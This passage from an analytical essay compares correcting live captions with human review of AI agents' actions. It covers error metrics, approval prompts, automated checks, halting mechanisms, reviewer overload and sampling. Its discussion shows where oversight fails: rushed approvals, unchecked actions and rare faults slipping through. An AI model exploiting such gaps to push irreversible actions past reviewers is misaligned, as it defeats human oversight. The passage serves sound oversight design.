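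A system that shows a quick guess and then keeps revising it can look faster than it is. In its work on live translation, Google (2021) therefore measures lag until a word on the screen stops changing. A caption that appears after two seconds and that someone corrects after twelve has a lag of twelve seconds. A second measure, erasure, is the number of words the system erases and replaces for every word in the final text. By this measure, the Stuttgart editors did little harm, since they made a net of only about three corrections per hundred words. But a human correction usually comes later than the software's own revisions, on a line the reader has already left, which may be part of what bothered the DHH participants in Tokyo.

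Whether flicker reduces understanding is less clear. *Continuous Rating as Reliable Human Evaluation of Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2022) tested comprehension of live translated subtitles. The average score was 0.36 without flicker, and 0.33 and 0.31 in two layouts with it. The paper marks neither difference as statistically significant. People working offline scored 0.59, so following the text live was a much bigger handicap than the flicker.

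Unstable text also means that a corrector who reacts immediately may be fixing a word that the software is about to replace. With that study's standard display, 90% of words were final within three seconds of being translated, and 99% within seven. Waiting three seconds to be fairly sure of a word uses up more than half of the five-second limit before the corrector starts.

### Actions that cannot be corrected afterwards

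A wrong caption does limited damage in the seconds before someone corrects it, but an AI agent that deletes files or sends a message may do damage that a later correction cannot undo. None of the captioning studies deals with such cases, so the parallels here are inferences.

Anthropic grades the harm that its coding agent, Claude Code, might do on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file is a 0, because the user can fully reverse it. Deleting rows from a company's live database is a 7. Leaking a company's entire source code is a 10, and no one can undo that however quickly they notice. The same command can score differently in different situations. For example, a common command that discards all changes a programmer has not yet saved to the project's history can destroy a day's work, but is harmless if there are no such changes. Anthropic's automated check therefore examines the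 state of the project before allowing or blocking the command.

An organisation can hold an action until someone approves it, let it go ahead and undo it if necessary, or stop the whole system when something goes wrong.

Holding is possible because an agent, unlike a lecturer, can wait. No backlog builds up, but the agent sits idle while the user reads. If it works for five seconds between commands and the user takes ten seconds to check each one, the agent works for only a third of the time. If the user instead clicks "approve" after one second, it works for five-sixths of the time, so users who skip the reading immediately get their work done much faster.

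By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. The rule covered every command for 5% of users, and for another 43% it covered any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits nearly anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off altogether.

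These figures don't show that individual users become less careful with experience, because rules stay in place once written and so accumulate. The best evidence of such a change is still Anthropic's experiment, in which testers refused fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had seen. But each tester took part in only one session, and months of use could make people either more careless or better at spotting trouble. Anthropic also doesn't report how long the testers looked at each prompt, so it is unclear whether they ran out of patience or read the command and failed to see the danger. A longer delay would help only if they ran out of patience.

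Holding everything for a person to approve may not be the safest choice. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm (7 or higher on the scale) that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose the mode themselves, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems, which could explain part of the difference. Another limitation is that a model graded the sessions. But the automated check also did better in the experiment with paid testers.

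Letting an action go ahead and undoing it later is closest to what caption correctors do. It works for mistakes low on the scale if someone notices them before other work depends on them. Even then, undoing the action may not undo its effects. In Vaid's experiments, a rejected cheat stayed in the record and other agents copied it.

A fixed delay offers a compromise. Some email programs hold a sent message for a few seconds so that the sender can call it back, and an agent's actions could likewise wait, then go ahead unless a reviewer objected. But if actions arrive every 4.8 seconds and each takes six seconds to check, one in five goes ahead unchecked. A skipped caption error leaves one more wrong word, whereas a skipped agent action could be a 0 or a 10, and the reviewer won't know which without looking. For irreversible actions, it would be safer to block any action that no one has checked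 in time.

OpenAI uses a default of this kind to stop its systems. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, the company halts the process that caused it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

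The 35 seconds correspond only to the last line of the caption budget, the display of a correction that someone has already made. Before those 35 seconds begin, a monitor has to raise the alarm and someone has to decide what it means, which may take most of the 30 minutes. If an agent ran one command every five seconds, it could run 360 while staff were still looking into the alert and seven more after the order to halt. A halt at that speed can cut short a long series of small harms. It comes too late for a single command that leaks a company's source code, so someone or something has to check such a command before it runs.

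## How accurate is accurate enough, for captions and for AI output

Correction leaves some errors in the text however long the delay, so someone has to decide how many are acceptable. Kuhn and colleagues asked 25 deaf and hard-of-hearing people about this in three focus groups. One group used spoken language, another used sign language, and the third consisted of university students. All 25 participants used hearing aids, cochlear implants or similar devices.

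The participants watched the science video that the Stuttgart editors had corrected, and they saw it on a projector with the sound on. Kuhn and colleagues divided it into four parts, each with automatic captions at a different word error rate (WER). After each part, the participants rated how understandable the captions were, from 1 to 7. One person left some scales blank, so there were 24 complete sets of ratings.

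Participants rated captions with a word error rate of 2.2% or 4.9% significantly better than those with 9.5% or 14.7%. Ratings did not differ significantly within either pair. Participants also complained that the speaker talked too fast in the parts with more errors, although the pace was similar throughout. Errors apparently take up reading time, which makes the text seem to move faster.

Kuhn and colleagues conclude that corrected captions reach "the range of high acceptability".

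### The gap between 4.9% and 9.5%

The focus groups rated only uncorrected captions, so that conclusion is based on comparing error rates. The 20 corrected transcripts had word error rates between 5.2% and 7.4%, and the nearest rates among the captions the focus groups rated were 4.9% and 9.5%.

If ratings fall in a straight line between those two levels, the average corrected transcript, at 6.2%, would be 28% of the way from the better rating to the worse one ((6.2 − 4.9) / (9.5 − 4.9)). The best group's transcript would be 7% of the way and the worst group's 54%. On this assumption, the conclusion is about right. But the ratings are also compatible with readers tolerating errors until the WER reaches about 6% and then rating transcripts sharply lower, in which case the average group just missed the target.

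Each error level also came with a different part of the video. Kuhn and colleagues list the WERs of ten speech recognition services for each part, and each of the four levels matches only one part. The participants must have seen the levels in the order 14.7%, 4.9%, 9.5%, 2.2%, with the worst captions first, when the subject was new to them, and the best last. Practice can't fully explain the ratings, because the third part received worse ratings than the second, but the third part might have been harder to follow. Showing each part at all four error levels, to different viewers, would have settled this.

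The statistical test also has a problem, though probably a harmless one. Kuhn and colleagues report it as F(3, 92), but the 92 would be correct only if 96 people had each given one rating (96 − 4). Instead, 24 people gave four ratings each, and a test that accounted for this would have 69 in place of 92. Some people rate everything high and others rate everything low. Ignoring this usually makes real differences harder to detect, so the error levels probably did matter to these viewers.

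The safest reading is that German readers of captions for a clearly spoken science video became noticeably less satisfied once the error rate passed some point between 5% and 9.5%. The best editing groups probably stayed below that point, and it is a reasonable guess that the average group did too.

### Mistakes by people and mistakes by machines

The focus groups judged human captioners more leniently than software. One participant called human captioners' mistakes "forgivable", while others described automatic captions as irritating and unreliable. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that readers might accept automatic captions more readily if they knew people had worked on them.

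This could be sympathy for someone who is making an effort, or human mistakes could really be easier to read. An older study offers some evidence for the second explanation. Kushalnagar, Lasecki and Bigham (2012), in *A Readability Evaluation of Real-Time Crowd Captions in the Classroom*, showed 48 students, half of them DHH, three live transcripts of a lecture. A stenographer who charged $200 an hour had made one, speech recognition software another, and 20 untrained students the third, using the Scribe system. The readers saw two minutes of each, without sound. The 2013 article by Kushalnagar and colleagues adds eye-tracking and a count of the readers' comments:

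| Captions | Ease of following (1–5) | Positive comments | Negative comments | Readers who kept rereading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 3.15 | 25 | 15 | 11 |
| Professional | 3.09 | 10 | 32 | 16 |
| Automatic | 2.19 | 5 | 38 | 44 |

The ratings do not support the claim, made in both papers' abstracts, that readers preferred the crowd's captions to the professional's. The difference of 0.06 points is well within what chance would produce (p = 0.83), and the deaf readers' ratings alone showed no significant difference either. The comments do favour the crowd's captions, but the study used only one lecture and one stenographer.

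More surprisingly, the crowd's captions contained about a quarter fewer words than the professional's, running at 134 words a minute compared with 181. Deleting that many words gives a WER of roughly 25%, yet readers found the crowd's captions as easy to follow as the professional's. Kushalnagar and colleagues think that typists drop the words that matter least. They also cite research that the most comfortable reading speed for captions is about 145 words a minute, which the professional's captions exceeded. But the readers could not hear the lecture, so they might have found the captions easy to follow even if a whole idea was missing.

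Both papers also assert that most people cannot tolerate an error rate of 10% or more. Neither paper varied the error rate to test this, and their own crowd captions are a counterexample if missing words count as errors.

The greater tolerance of human mistakes could also matter for AI output, although none of these studies tested this. If users are more forgiving of work that a person has worked on, a note saying that someone reviewed an AI's answer could make them accept it more readily, even if the reviewer changed nothing.

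### Giving errors different weights

A threshold for the plain WER is a poor guide to what readers will accept if they hardly notice some errors and stumble over others. *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions* (Kafle and Huenerfauth, 2017) illustrates this with two captions of a 20-word sentence about sending information to a "lead recruiter" for each of several teams. Both captions have five errors, a WER of 25%, but only the first is misleading. It changed the recruiter to a "relief worker" and the teams to "chains", and dropped two words. The second dropped five small words, such as "on" and "we".

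Their alternative, Automated-Caption Evaluation (ACE), first gives every error an impact between 0 and 1. Just under two-thirds of the impact (a weight of 0.65) depends on how hard it would be to guess the right word from the words around it. The rest depends on how far the meaning of the wrong word is from that of the right one. The score for a sentence is then:

ACE = impact of the worst error / (log N − log n)

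N is the number of words spoken, and n is the number of errors. Lower scores are better, and the first caption scores 0.65 while the second scores 0.28. Both have the same N and n, so the difference comes entirely from the worst error in each.

Kafle and Huenerfauth then showed 30 DHH people 45 pairs of captions. The captions in each pair had the same WER, but ACE rated one as better. The participants also rated that caption higher, by a median of 2.5 points on a ten-level scale. Their ratings correlated at 0.74 with ACE and only 0.11 with WER.

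The second figure is weaker evidence against WER than it looks. All the captions had WERs of about 25% to 30%, a range too narrow for WER to predict much. Unlike real caption readers, the participants also saw the correct sentence at the top of the screen, which showed them how misleading each error was.

Broadcasters and regulators more often use the NER model, which Pablo Romero-Fresco developed for live subtitles. A trained evaluator compares the captions with the speech and grades every error. According to *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English*, which Romero-Fresco wrote with Nazaret Fresno, a minor error does not affect comprehension. A standard error causes confusion or omits something the viewer needs. A serious error gives the viewer a new meaning that is believable and wrong. The score is:

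NER = (N − E − R) / N × 100

N is the number of words in the captions. E is the total deduction for poor editing, such as leaving out a point, and R is the total for words that the captioner or software got wrong. The deduction is 0.25 for a minor error, 0.5 for a standard error and 1 for a serious error. Captions pass if they score at least 98.

In the earlier example from the chemistry lecture, "twenty four lexus" would probably be a standard error, because readers can see that it is wrong. A caption that read "three-fold axis" when the speaker said "two-fold axis" would be a serious error, because no reader would suspect it. An error's grade under the NER model therefore depends partly on whether readers can detect it, which neither WER nor ACE measures directly.

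A score of 98 allows a deduction of 2 points per 100 words, which could be eight minor errors or two serious ones. At 150 words a minute, captions could contain three believable falsehoods every minute and still pass.

Romero-Fresco and Fresno's figures also show that many minor errors can outweigh more serious ones in an NER score. In a 2018 test on British television clips, Microsoft's captions had about 21 errors a minute, 35% of them standard or serious. Google's had about 28, 20% of them standard or serious. Google's captions therefore had fewer errors that could confuse or mislead viewers (5.6 a minute, against 7.4). But their NER score was lower (95.5, against 96) because they had so many minor errors, mostly in punctuation.

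Human captioners in the same research usually passed. In a 2020 comparison, stenographers averaged 99.1, respeakers 98.6 and automatic captions 96.3. The first automatic captions to pass regularly came from two Canadian broadcasters in 2020–21, whose captions reached 98 in 52 of 55 samples. These results took a good deal of human work. Staff at one broadcaster loaded news scripts and local names into the software in advance, and staff at the other compiled glossaries with phonetic spellings.

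WER is still the usual measure, but the result depends heavily on scoring conventions. In *OpenWER*, Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026) scored the same automatic transcripts in 52 languages with three software packages and got average WERs of 43.4%, 39.6% and 35.7%. A service's promise of a WER below 5% therefore means little unless the service also states its scoring rules.

### What television viewers thought

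Thompson and colleagues compared all of these measures with viewers' ratings in the television survey that also showed how much viewers dislike delay. The participants gave 4,832 ratings of 70 clips, covering news, finance, sport, talk shows and competitions. The ratings of captions that were in time with the sound allow a comparison of accuracy alone:

| | Broadcaster's captions | Automatic captions |
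|---|---|---|
| Average WER (lower is better) | 33.8% | 17.2% |
| Average ACE2, a newer version of ACE (lower is better) | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Average NER (higher is better) | 95.3 | 94.3 |
| Clips with an NER score of 98 or more | 11 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| Viewers' average rating of quality (1–7) | 5.09 | 5.20 |

The broadcasters' captions had twice the WER of the automatic ones, and viewers liked them about equally. Thompson and colleagues conclude that WER makes automatic captions look better than they are when one compares them with human captions. ACE2 does the same to a smaller degree. NER errs slightly in the other direction, because it penalises missing speaker names and punctuation more than viewers do. (Nobody outside the broadcasters knows exactly how they made each caption, but most were probably the work of people.)

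This is also better evidence that human errors are easier to tolerate than the focus groups' remarks are. The two kinds of captions appeared in the same style in the same video player, so sympathy for the captioner is unlikely to explain the result. Broadcasters' captions often left out whole stretches of speech, which raises the WER a lot but leaves the remaining text readable. Automatic captions contained mistakes in unusual names, such as "tick tock" for "TikTok".

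Within each kind of caption, the measures did predict which clips viewers would like, though much better for one kind than for the other. A correlation of 1 or −1 would be a perfect prediction:

| Correlation with viewers' ratings | Broadcaster's captions | Automatic captions |
|---|---|---|
| WER | −0.69 | −0.39 |
| ACE2 | −0.63 | −0.29 |
| NER | 0.65 | 0.38 |

Squaring these correlations gives the share of the differences in ratings between clips that each measure accounts for. WER accounts for 47% with broadcasters' captions but only 15% with automatic ones. WER varied less among the automatic captions, which would weaken its correlation somewhat, but NER's correlation fell by about as much even though its scores varied more. ACE2 was designed for automatic captions and DHH readers, yet it was the worst at predicting those readers' ratings of automatic captions. NER needs trained evaluators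 and the original video, but it predicted ratings no better than counting wrong words.

Viewers gave sports clips low ratings that none of the measures predicted, so the measures missed some of what viewers cared about. Individual opinions also differed widely, with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 to 2 points on many clips. Hard-of-hearing and hearing viewers leaned more towards automatic captions than deaf viewers did, and people under 35 more than older people, at least when the captions were on time. Nearly half of the participants moved the captions to another part of the screen, and most changed the text size or line length. A single accuracy threshold would suit some viewers much better than others.

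The survey is limited because all its automatic captions came from one company, all participants lived in the United States, and people with university degrees were overrepresented.

Its results are hard to reconcile with a fixed threshold of around 5%. The Stuttgart focus groups were clearly less satisfied at a WER of 9.5%, whereas American viewers gave automatic captions an average rating of 5.2 out of 7 at 17.2%. The American viewers could replay clips, and live television has more slips of the tongue and interruptions than a scripted video, which raises the WER without necessarily confusing anyone. The scoring rules and the language also differed. Any of these differences could change the threshold, so a figure from one setting is unreliable even for captions in another.

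### The numbers in the rules

Regulators still need a number they can enforce. From 2012, Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, required live English captions to match 95% of the spoken words. In 2014, broadcasters reported that they could not meet this standard and that every English-language broadcaster was breaking the rule. Captioners who tried to transcribe every word fell behind during fast speech, then dropped long passages to catch up.

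The CRTC's *English-language closed captioning mandatory quality standards relating to the accuracy rate* (2019) replaced the old test with an NER score of at least 98, which became mandatory in March 2020. Each broadcaster has to score two live programmes a month. The CRTC requires certified evaluators because evaluators with only three hours of training gave inconsistent scores in a trial. A captioning technology company wanted the minimum raised to 99, but the CRTC refused, mainly because 98 was already the international standard. It cited no evidence that viewers' experience changes at 98, and Thompson and colleagues found that viewers were fairly satisfied with many clips that scored lower.

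The rule for French is different. According to the CRTC's *TV Access for People who are Deaf or Hard of Hearing*, live French captions have a target of 85% accuracy, and pre-recorded programmes in either language have a target of 100%. (The 85% and the 98 are not comparable, because an NER score deducts only a quarter of a point for a minor error.)

In May 2026, the CRTC (2026) extended captioning rules to streaming services. A legal summary on Mondaq gives a standard of 100% for new pre-recorded originals, including speaker names and sounds, but no fixed standard for live programmes. The regulator will monitor the quality of live captions instead.

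Britain's regulator has also adopted the NER model. The United States has no such measure yet, though there is a proposal to use NER. Thompson and colleagues warn that captioners could aim for a high score and lose sight of what viewers need. They want regulators to deal with delays first, since delays are easier to fix than inaccuracy.

### Satisfaction and understanding

All the ratings so far measure how satisfied people are or how well they believe they understood, not how well they actually understood. In the survey by Thompson and colleagues, ratings of quality and understanding correlated at 0.72. But each viewer gave both ratings straight after the same clip, and a viewer can be confidently wrong about what someone said.

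Delay lowered viewers' ratings of caption quality more than their ratings of their own understanding, so viewers can be quite annoyed by captions they still believe they can follow.

Direct tests of comprehension are scarcer. Kushalnagar and colleagues did not test comprehension, but they cite a 2008 study by Denis Burnham and others in which shortening the text of television captions did not reduce comprehension for deaf adults, whether they were good or poor readers. That supports the idea that a high WER can be harmless when the errors are sensible omissions.

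Kafle and Huenerfauth used comprehension to design ACE. In an earlier experiment, 30 DHH people had answered questions about passages with speech recognition errors, and the weight of 0.65 best predicted their answers. Comprehension therefore seems to depend slightly more on whether readers can guess the missing word than on how wrong the replacement is. But the experiment did not measure whether the readers were satisfied.

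None of this work shows that people who rate captions as good enough have understood enough. The same caution applies to user ratings of AI systems, especially when users cannot find out what the system got wrong.

### From an error rate to expected harm

Knowing what an error rate omits helps in judging whether a threshold for captions could also apply to AI output. The captioning studies don't work this out, so the following calculation is an inference from them.

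Suppose a machine makes several types of error. For each type, f is the number of errors per 1,000 outputs. Some of them do no harm, because the user notices them in time or fills in the right meaning from context. Let u be the share that get past the user, and c the cost of each one that does. A type of error then causes a harm of f × u × c on average. Averages can be added up even if the errors tend to occur together, so the total is:

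expected harm = f₁u₁c₁ + f₂u₂c₂ + f₃u₃c₃ + …

An error rate is only the sum of the f's. It contains no information about u or c.

Now take a caption reader and the user of an AI agent, both with an error rate of 5%. Of every 1,000 words or actions, 50 are wrong. To keep the comparison simple, assume that both machines make the same mix of minor, standard and serious errors, and that the same share get past the user. The caption reader's serious error is a believable wrong word, which costs ten minutes of confusion when studying for an exam. The agent's serious error deletes data that takes 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes, to restore. All of these figures are invented:

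| Type of error | Errors per 1,000 | Share that get past the user | Cost of each, captions | Expected harm, captions | Cost of each, agent | Expected harm, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 40 | 10% | 0.1 min | 0.4 min | 0.1 min | 0.4 min |
| Standard | 9 | 30% | 1 min | 2.7 min | 1 min | 2.7 min |
| Serious | 1 | 90% | 10 min | 9 min | 6,000 min | 5,400 min |
| Total | 50 | | | 12.1 min | | 5,403.1 min |

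The caption reader loses about 12 minutes for every 1,000 words, which take six to seven minutes to say. That is a poor result for someone who needs every detail, but most of the 50 errors do hardly any damage. The agent's user loses 90 hours on average for every 1,000 actions, nearly all of it from a single error.

With the same mix of errors, the agent's error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.011%, or one error in 9,000 actions, to bring its expected harm down to the caption reader's 12.1 minutes. The NER model gives both machines the same score, 98.45, because under its weights each loses 40 × 0.25 + 9 × 0.5 + 1, or 15.5 points per 1,000. An agent with that score would pass the Canadian test even if it destroyed a database once in every 1,000 actions.

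A target for the error rate could also lead developers to fix the wrong errors. Eliminating 25 of the agent's minor errors would halve the error rate to 2.5% but reduce the expected harm by only a quarter of a minute. Eliminating only the deletion would lower the error rate just to 4.9% but reduce the expected harm to about three minutes.

Even the expected harm may make the agent look safer than it is, because 90 hours is only an average. Most stretches of 100 actions would go smoothly, and then the user would lose 100 hours in one. A company that could absorb many small losses might not survive one very large one, and some losses can't be repaired.

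### Where a threshold carries over

There is a case in which the error rate is all that matters. If u × c has the same value k for every type of error, the formula becomes:

expected harm = k × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The harm is then proportional to the error rate, and anyone who knows how much harm is acceptable can calculate the highest acceptable rate. In practice u × c will never be exactly equal for all errors, but a threshold is still useful if the errors are small, visible to the user and similar in harm, because no single type can then account for most of the total harm. The same threshold works for another system only if the average u × c is also about the same. In the example, that average is 0.24 minutes per error for the captions and 108 minutes for the agent.

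Some AI output probably meets these conditions. Someone who attended a meeting can read AI-written minutes much as a viewer reads captions, recognising most of the mistakes and ignoring the trivial ones. To set an error limit for that use, one could ask readers to rate minutes with different error rates, as Kuhn and colleagues did with captions. The same minutes might need a much stricter limit for a colleague who missed the meeting, because that reader has nothing to compare them with and u would be higher.

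Most work that people give to agents does not meet these conditions. As Anthropic's scale of harm for Claude Code illustrates, errors that count equally in an error rate can differ enormously in the harm they do. Some captions don't meet the conditions either. In a medical appointment, a caption that reads "fifty milligrams" instead of "fifteen" has only one wrong word, but the error is believable and possibly dangerous. The Stuttgart ratings came from an entertaining science video, so a clinic should not rely on them.

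Where the conditions fail, an organisation could set a separate limit for each type of error, with a very low one for serious errors. It is much harder to prove that a system meets such a low limit. If one action in 1,000 causes serious harm, a reviewer who inspects 500 randomly chosen actions has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of finding no serious errors. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, the reviewer would have to inspect about 3,000 actions and find no serious errors, assuming they would recognise any that occurred.

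## Choosing what to check when there is too much to check

An agent that runs one command every five seconds takes 3,000 actions in just over four hours. Inspecting those actions at three minutes each takes 150 hours, so reviewers have to either choose which ones to check or rush through all of them.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this limit as an inequality. If V outputs arrive in a given period, each needs L minutes of a reviewer's time, and the reviewers have C minutes between them, they can check everything properly only if:

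V × L ≤ C

Suppose a company's AI produces 10,000 outputs a month that each take three minutes to check properly, and its only reviewer has 600 minutes a month. Checking everything would take 30,000 minutes, so the ratio C / (V × L) is 2%. The reviewer can check 200 outputs properly and ignore the rest, spend 3.6 seconds on each output, or do something in between.

### What hurried review does

Patent offices have long experience of hurried checking. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, studied 1.4 million applications that the US Patent Office decided between 2002 and 2012. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, and most promotions cut their allotted time by 10% to 15%. For an application about artificial intelligence, the allotted time falls from 45.1 hours at the lowest grade in the study to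 23.4 at the highest.

Frakes and Wasserman followed the same patent examiners through promotions that reduced their time per application, so the results don't simply reflect different people at different grades. With less time, examiners searched less for earlier inventions, made fewer of the rejections that take longest to justify, and granted more patents. The last promotions also reduce supervision, which could raise grants too, but the earlier ones reduce examiners' time without changing their supervision.

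Examiners at the top grade had a grant rate 29% higher than those at the bottom, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), and Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling every examiner's time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. The extra patents seem to contain more mistakes, which would not be expected if the slower examiners had simply been too strict. A review on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss new research, describes the later evidence for this, which comes from challenges in the United States and from foreign decisions on the same inventions. Applicants rejected by hurried examiners, however, were no more likely to appeal.

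The mistakes go mostly one way because an examiner who finds no reason to reject an application has to grant it. Many people who review AI output are in a similar position, since they can approve with a click but have to explain an objection. If the parallel holds, reviewers who are short of time will approve too much rather than make random errors in both directions.

Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the load keeps growing. Naito calculates that when V × L grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity once delays overload by 2.6 years. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left before overload. The load can also jump suddenly. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting.

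Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis and has in mind patent offices, courts and journals, which cannot control how much people submit. A company that runs its own agents can run fewer of them, but then it gets less work done.

### Pointing correctors to likely errors

Correctors of live captions might save time if the software marked the words it had probably got wrong. Most speech recognisers attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to every word. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested whether these scores are good enough to identify likely errors.

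They transcribed 90 three-minute English recordings with nine services and treated every word below a threshold as a suspected error. Precision here means the share of suspected words that really were wrong, and recall means the share of wrong words that the threshold caught:

| Service | WER | Best threshold (average) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
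| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Amazon | 8% | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Deepgram | 12% | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| IBM | 15% | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

About half of the flagged words were correct, and about half of the wrong words were not flagged. These figures are optimistic, because Kuhn and colleagues chose the best threshold for each transcript after learning which words were wrong. A live service would have to guess the threshold, and the best one varied considerably between transcripts from the same service. The figures also leave out words that the software missed, since a missing word has no score.

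Then 36 native speakers of German corrected three transcripts while the audio played, with no chance to replay it. Whisper had made the transcripts, which had word error rates of 5.5% to 6.3%. Everyone used three versions of the editor in varying order. One had no marks, and the other two put a wavy red line under words with low scores, like a spellchecker:

| Highlighting | Words marked | Average fall in WER | Usefulness of the marks (1–7) |
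|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 47% | – |
| Balanced | about 4% | 48% | 4.1 |
| Heavy | 13–21% | 45% | 3.3 |

The differences in WER are well within what chance would produce (p = 0.77). Eighteen people preferred the balanced version, 16 preferred no marks and four preferred the heavy version. The total is 38, apparently because two people without a clear preference were counted twice. Of the 16 who commented on the marks, ten found them irritating and seven said they had started to ignore them.

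The results also bear on how many correctors a lecture needs. These people worked alone and removed nearly half of the errors, whereas the earlier Stuttgart teams of three removed a third. The recordings averaged 466 words and contained about 28 errors each. One person working alone removed roughly four errors a minute, compared with 1.4 for each member of a team. The difference could be because the clips were short, because the editor highlighted the word being spoken, which made it easier to keep one's place, or because there were no colleagues who might fix an error first.

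### Why the marks did not help

If 60 of 1,000 words are wrong and the software detects errors with precision and recall of 0.5, it marks 60 words, of which 30 are wrong and 30 are right. A corrector who checks only the marked words misses the other 30 errors, while one who reads everything doesn't need the marks and also has to deal with 30 false alarms.

The scores do help distinguish wrong words from right ones. In this example the software marks 50% of the wrong words but only 3.2% of the right ones (30 of 940), so it is about 16 times as likely to mark a wrong word as a right one. But there are so many more right words than wrong ones that it marks 30 of each.

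A higher threshold doesn't solve this, because the scores of correct and incorrect words overlap, and most scores in both groups are close to 1. Any threshold high enough to catch most of the errors also marks many correct words. The heavy version marked 13% to 21% of the words in transcripts where about 6% were wrong, so most of its marks must have been false even if it caught every error.

Better speech recognition would make the marks less reliable unless the scores improved too. If only 20 words in 1,000 are wrong, software that still marks 50% of the wrong words and 3.2% of the right ones marks 10 wrong words and 31 right ones, so precision falls to 24%.

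With balanced highlighting, the odds that people changed a word were 2.6 times higher if the software had underlined it. The overall result didn't improve, perhaps because people overlooked more of the unmarked errors. Kuhn and colleagues cite an older study in which marks drew attention away from some errors. The underlined errors may also have been the most obvious ones, which people would have fixed anyway.

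### Three ways to spend 200 checks

Marks should be more useful to a reviewer who can't look at everything, because the reviewer can use them to choose what to look at. None of the captioning studies tested this, so the calculation below uses invented numbers.

The company in the earlier example has 10,000 outputs and time to check 200. Suppose that 200 of the outputs are faulty and that the reviewer notices half of the faults in the outputs they check. Suppose also that 200 of the outputs are risky actions, such as deleting data, and that four of these are faulty. Each faulty risky action loses the company 6,000 minutes of work, and every other fault loses it ten. Together, the faults lose it 25,960 minutes.

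The reviewer could pick outputs at random, check those that the software flags with a precision and recall of 0.5, or check all the risky actions:

| Outputs checked | Faults among them | Faults noticed | Minutes saved | Share of the total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4 | 2 | 260 | 1% |
| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 6,490 | 25% |
| Risky | 4 | 2 | 12,000 | 46% |

Checking flagged outputs finds 25 times as many faults as either alternative, but checking the risky actions prevents nearly twice as much harm. The difference in harm prevented depends on how much worse a faulty risky action is than an ordinary fault. The flagged outputs include two faulty risky actions and 98 ordinary faults, while the risky outputs include all four faulty risky actions. Checking the risky actions is therefore better if a faulty one does more than 49 times as much harm as an ordinary fault (98 / 2).

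The comparison also favors flagging. If the software wrongly flagged 3.2% of correct outputs, as the caption scores did, it would flag about 413 outputs. The reviewer would have time to check fewer than half of them and would notice about 24 faults instead of 50.

Checking by possible harm is practical because people can often recognise a risky action before they know whether it is wrong. For example, a rule can pick out every command that deletes files. Such a rule will sometimes misjudge the risk, and it does nothing about the 196 ordinary faults.

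### What a random sample can find

Of the three methods in that table, only random sampling shows how often the machine is wrong overall, even though it looks like a waste of time there. This is because flagged and risky outputs are not typical of the rest. Suppose a reviewer finds two faults in 200 random outputs and is known, perhaps from a test with planted errors, to notice half of all faults. The best estimate is then that 2% of all outputs are faulty.

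Whether a sample turns up a particular kind of fault depends on how many there are. Let p be the checked share, s the share of faults that the reviewer notices in the outputs they check, and k the number of faults. The reviewer finds any one fault with probability ps and misses it with probability 1 − ps. All k escape with probability (1 − ps)^k, so:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − ps)^k

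With an s of 50%, the formula gives:

| Faults (k) | 5% of outputs checked | 20% of outputs checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 10 | 22% | 65% |
| 28 | 51% | 95% |
| 100 | 92% | over 99.9% |

Sampling therefore reveals common faults and misses rare ones. In the company's case, where p is 2%, the reviewer has an 87% chance of noticing at least one of the 200 faults, but only a 4% chance of noticing any of the four that account for most of the cost.

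A checker may need to notice a common fault only once. If an AI system misreads dates in a certain format, for example, someone who notices one case can search for all the others. This doesn't help find faults that occur only once.

The formula can also help a reviewer choose between checking a few outputs carefully and checking many quickly, because only the product of p and s matters. Suppose the reviewer spends half as long on each output and so checks 10% of them instead of 5%. If s falls from 50% to 40%, the product rises from 2.5% to 4% and checking faster is better, but if s falls to 20%, the product drops to 2%. The patent study shows that examiners do worse when they have less time, but it doesn't measure s.

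An organisation that uses AI for several tasks doesn't have to sample them all equally. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents a rule that learns from each human check which tasks most need more of them. It matched the accuracy of equal sampling with up to 22.7% fewer human labels in one comparison and 4.5% fewer in another. The rule reduces the work of measuring but doesn't make rare faults easier to find.

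### Whether a language model's confidence is reliable enough

Flags on a language model's output usually come from a confidence measure too. Researchers often rate such measures by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would get 0.5 and a perfect measure 1. The confidence scores from the nine speech recognition services had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.87.

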